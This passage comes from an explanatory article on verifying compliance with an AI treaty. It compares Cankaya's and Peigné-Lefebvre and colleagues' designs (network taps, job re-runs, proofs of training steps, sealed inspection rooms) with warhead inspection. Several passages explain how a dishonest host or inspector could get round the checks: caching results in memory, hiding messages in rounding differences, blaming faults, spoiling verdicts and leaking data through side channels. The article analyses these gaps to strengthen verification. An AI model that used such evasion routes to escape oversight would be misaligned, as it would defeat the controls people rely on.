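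The total also leaves out a common way of training large models, in which the chips inside one server share the work of a single layer. The chips must add up their results at every layer, and the standard software does not always add them in the same order. In tests, the settings that fixed the order cut communication speed by 64% or 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that the milder of these could make each step take 6% to 10% longer. They also argue that the chips could do most of this communication while computing, and that a purpose-built program, which nobody has written yet, could avoid the slowdown.

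Storage could be another obstacle. One copy of the weights is 810 GB, and the estimate allows for keeping the last 100 copies, or 81 TB. The host would need 81,000 TB to let the inspector choose from all 100,000 steps after the run. Otherwise, the host would have to keep occasional copies and recalculate the steps in between, or the inspector would have to choose steps during training.

The 36-month figure is the least certain, because no one has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof, in the chip's own arithmetic, of the stage of training that calculates how to change the weights. Until someone does, the figure is better read as a target than a forecast. The researchers want to see such a proof for a model with a million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and say that a fundamental obstacle to it would force them to redesign the protocol.

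### How the designs compare with the warhead protocol

Cankaya cites two warhead inspection systems, TRIS and CIVET, as precedents for the sealed room. CIVET, an information barrier that predates TRIS, ran jointly written software on hardware that both sides could inspect. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention IAEA safeguards and chemical weapons inspections, which are precedents for inspection in general. Both designs arguably most resemble the Princeton protocol with preloaded detectors, but the comparison in this table is an interpretation, not the designers' own.

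| | Preloaded detectors | Cankaya | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The host preloads the detectors | The inspector's tap hashes the traffic | The host hashes its plans and results, and taps hash the traffic |
| Late random choice | Which detectors go with which item | Which recorded jobs to run again | Which steps and numbers to prove |
| Physical witness | Neutrons that pass through the item | Light copied from the cable | Messages copied between machines |
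| What a failure reveals | Part of the warhead's image | That a check failed, and perhaps which data | That the host could not prove a step |

Cankaya's design provides stronger commitment than the warhead protocol. A warhead host prepares its own preloads and can tailor them to a hoax, whereas the tap records whatever passes through the cable. A host could still lie in its manifest, but the re-run would expose the lie if the inspector picked that job.

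Random selection is much weaker for AI workloads than for warheads. Every warhead in a batch is measured, and the inspector randomly chooses only which detectors to assign to it, so one round catches a single hoax among 25 candidates 96% of the time. In a data centre, nearly all the work goes unchecked. A single banned request among 17 billion would have a 1 in 1.6 million chance of entering a sample of 10,800.

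The physical evidence is also less direct than in warhead inspection, where neutrons pass through the warhead itself. A tap records only what enters and leaves a group of chips. A successful re-run shows that the declared job produces the recorded answer, but not that the chips did the job in the declared way or did nothing else at the same time. Cankaya suggests comparing the declared jobs with what the chips could have done in that time, but the research on this is still unpublished.

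Both sides may still have to trust the tap. An inspector could guess predictable traffic, hash the guess and see whether the hashes match. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues prevent this by mixing a secret key into the hash. The host and the tap know the key, but the inspector must not. In the stronger version of the design, however, the inspector owns the tap, so the host would have to trust the inspector's device to keep the key secret from the inspector. The researchers leave the problem of a compromised tap unsolved.

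Both AI designs reveal less than the warhead protocol when an honest host fails a check. If the host positions a warhead incorrectly, the detectors show the inspector part of the warhead's design, whereas the inspector learns little from a failed re-run beyond the fact that it failed. The host still has to explain the failure, and Cankaya expects the two sides to agree on steps that disclose progressively more until they find the cause.

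A dishonest inspector could also use failures to leak the host's secrets. The inspector's computer in the sealed room has access to them and could give a wrong verdict on purpose. Cankaya counts each wrong verdict as one bit of information and proposes limiting the number of faults. The limit would have to be strict, because the inspector also learns which check failed. If the computer can choose which of 10,000 checks to spoil, a single fault could convey about 13 bits. Wiping the computer's memory after every check would make this harder.

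### Objections and replies

Neither design monitors everything inside a server. The training taps record messages between machines but not the much faster traffic among the chips within one machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues rely on the hashed intermediate results to cover that traffic, but the host's own chips produce those hashes. The team would like the chips to hash the traffic in a protected area, but current chips cannot do this fast enough.

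Cankaya proposes checking what comes out of a group of chips instead of looking inside it. Everything that comes out has to match a declared job, and Cankaya argues that hidden work is of little use if its results cannot get out. But the host could leave results in the machines' memory for later. To rule this out, the inspector can fill the memory with random data and ask for random pieces of it back immediately. If the host had kept something else there, some pieces would be missing.

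The host could fetch the missing pieces from another machine, but that takes one to two microseconds, while local memory responds in about a tenth of a microsecond. Wiping and checking a whole group's working memory would take tens of minutes, and its disks would take hours. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's by timing.

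Both designs are difficult to apply to full-scale training. For inference, the group of chips behind a tap can be small because only text and files need to cross the boundary. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data, so Cankaya would have to draw the boundary around the entire cluster or sample the internal traffic optically. Engineers are still testing whether splitters work reliably on such fast links.

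The training proof covers only the initial training of models that use all their weights for every token. It does not yet cover models that activate only some of their weights at a time, reinforcement learning, or training spread over several sites. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard these as additions to the basic design, and point out that every later version of a model starts from its initial training. But they acknowledge that partial activation and reinforcement learning are increasingly important for the most capable models. A treaty that covered only initial training would miss a growing part of what makes a model powerful.

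If two runs of the same job can give slightly different answers, a re-run cannot prove that the host lied, and the host could hide messages in the differences. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make the host use software that always adds numbers in the same order, with a measured overhead of up to 8.2%. Cankaya has the host avoid calculations whose results depend on which process finishes first, and record everything else that affects rounding, such as the type of chip, the software version and how the chips divide the work. During inference, only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment, and it can be recorded as a single number. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding of a model with 4 billion weights this way, but in a demonstration program that was not optimized for speed.

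Even when software is perfectly repeatable, a chip makes an undetected error about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 hours of operation. A run the size of Llama 3.1's takes about 10 million chip-hours, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 such errors. If each one spoiled the record of a different step, an honest host would fail between one and ten of 1,000 sampled steps. A dishonest host could blame its cheating on the same kind of error. The researchers hope statistical tests can distinguish cheating from real errors, which should be random or follow known patterns of hardware failure, but they list this as an open problem.

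False alarms would also weaken the audit of requests. If one honest re-run in 10,000 failed, a daily sample of 10,800 would contain about one failure on average, and only about a third of days would have none. If the inspector accepted one unexplained failure a day, the limit on banned requests would rise from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or from 0.028% to 0.044%. That loss is modest, but the political risk is greater. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the inspector treated every technical fault as a violation. The two sides would need to test the system for a long time beforehand to learn how often it fails and why.

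Data can also leave a building by routes other than the cable, such as radio waves, sound or the power supply. Cankaya proposes enclosures, filters on the power lines and equipment that drowns out stray signals with noise. These measures aim to keep hidden communication from the host's chips below about a thousand bits a second, since eliminating it would be far more expensive.

At that rate, copying out a model with 13 billion weights would take more than six years. But a thousand bits a second is also nearly 11 MB a day, or roughly two million words of text. A limit at this level would stop hidden training runs from exporting their results, but would still let a host get useful answers out of a hidden model. The sealed room needs much stricter protection, because the inspector's computer handles the host's secrets there and even a few leaked bits could matter. The room may need only three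 racks of equipment, so it should be easier to guard than a whole data centre.

The taps record only the cables they are attached to, so neither design can find a data centre the host has not declared. To find one, inspectors would still need the chip tracking and intelligence work described earlier.
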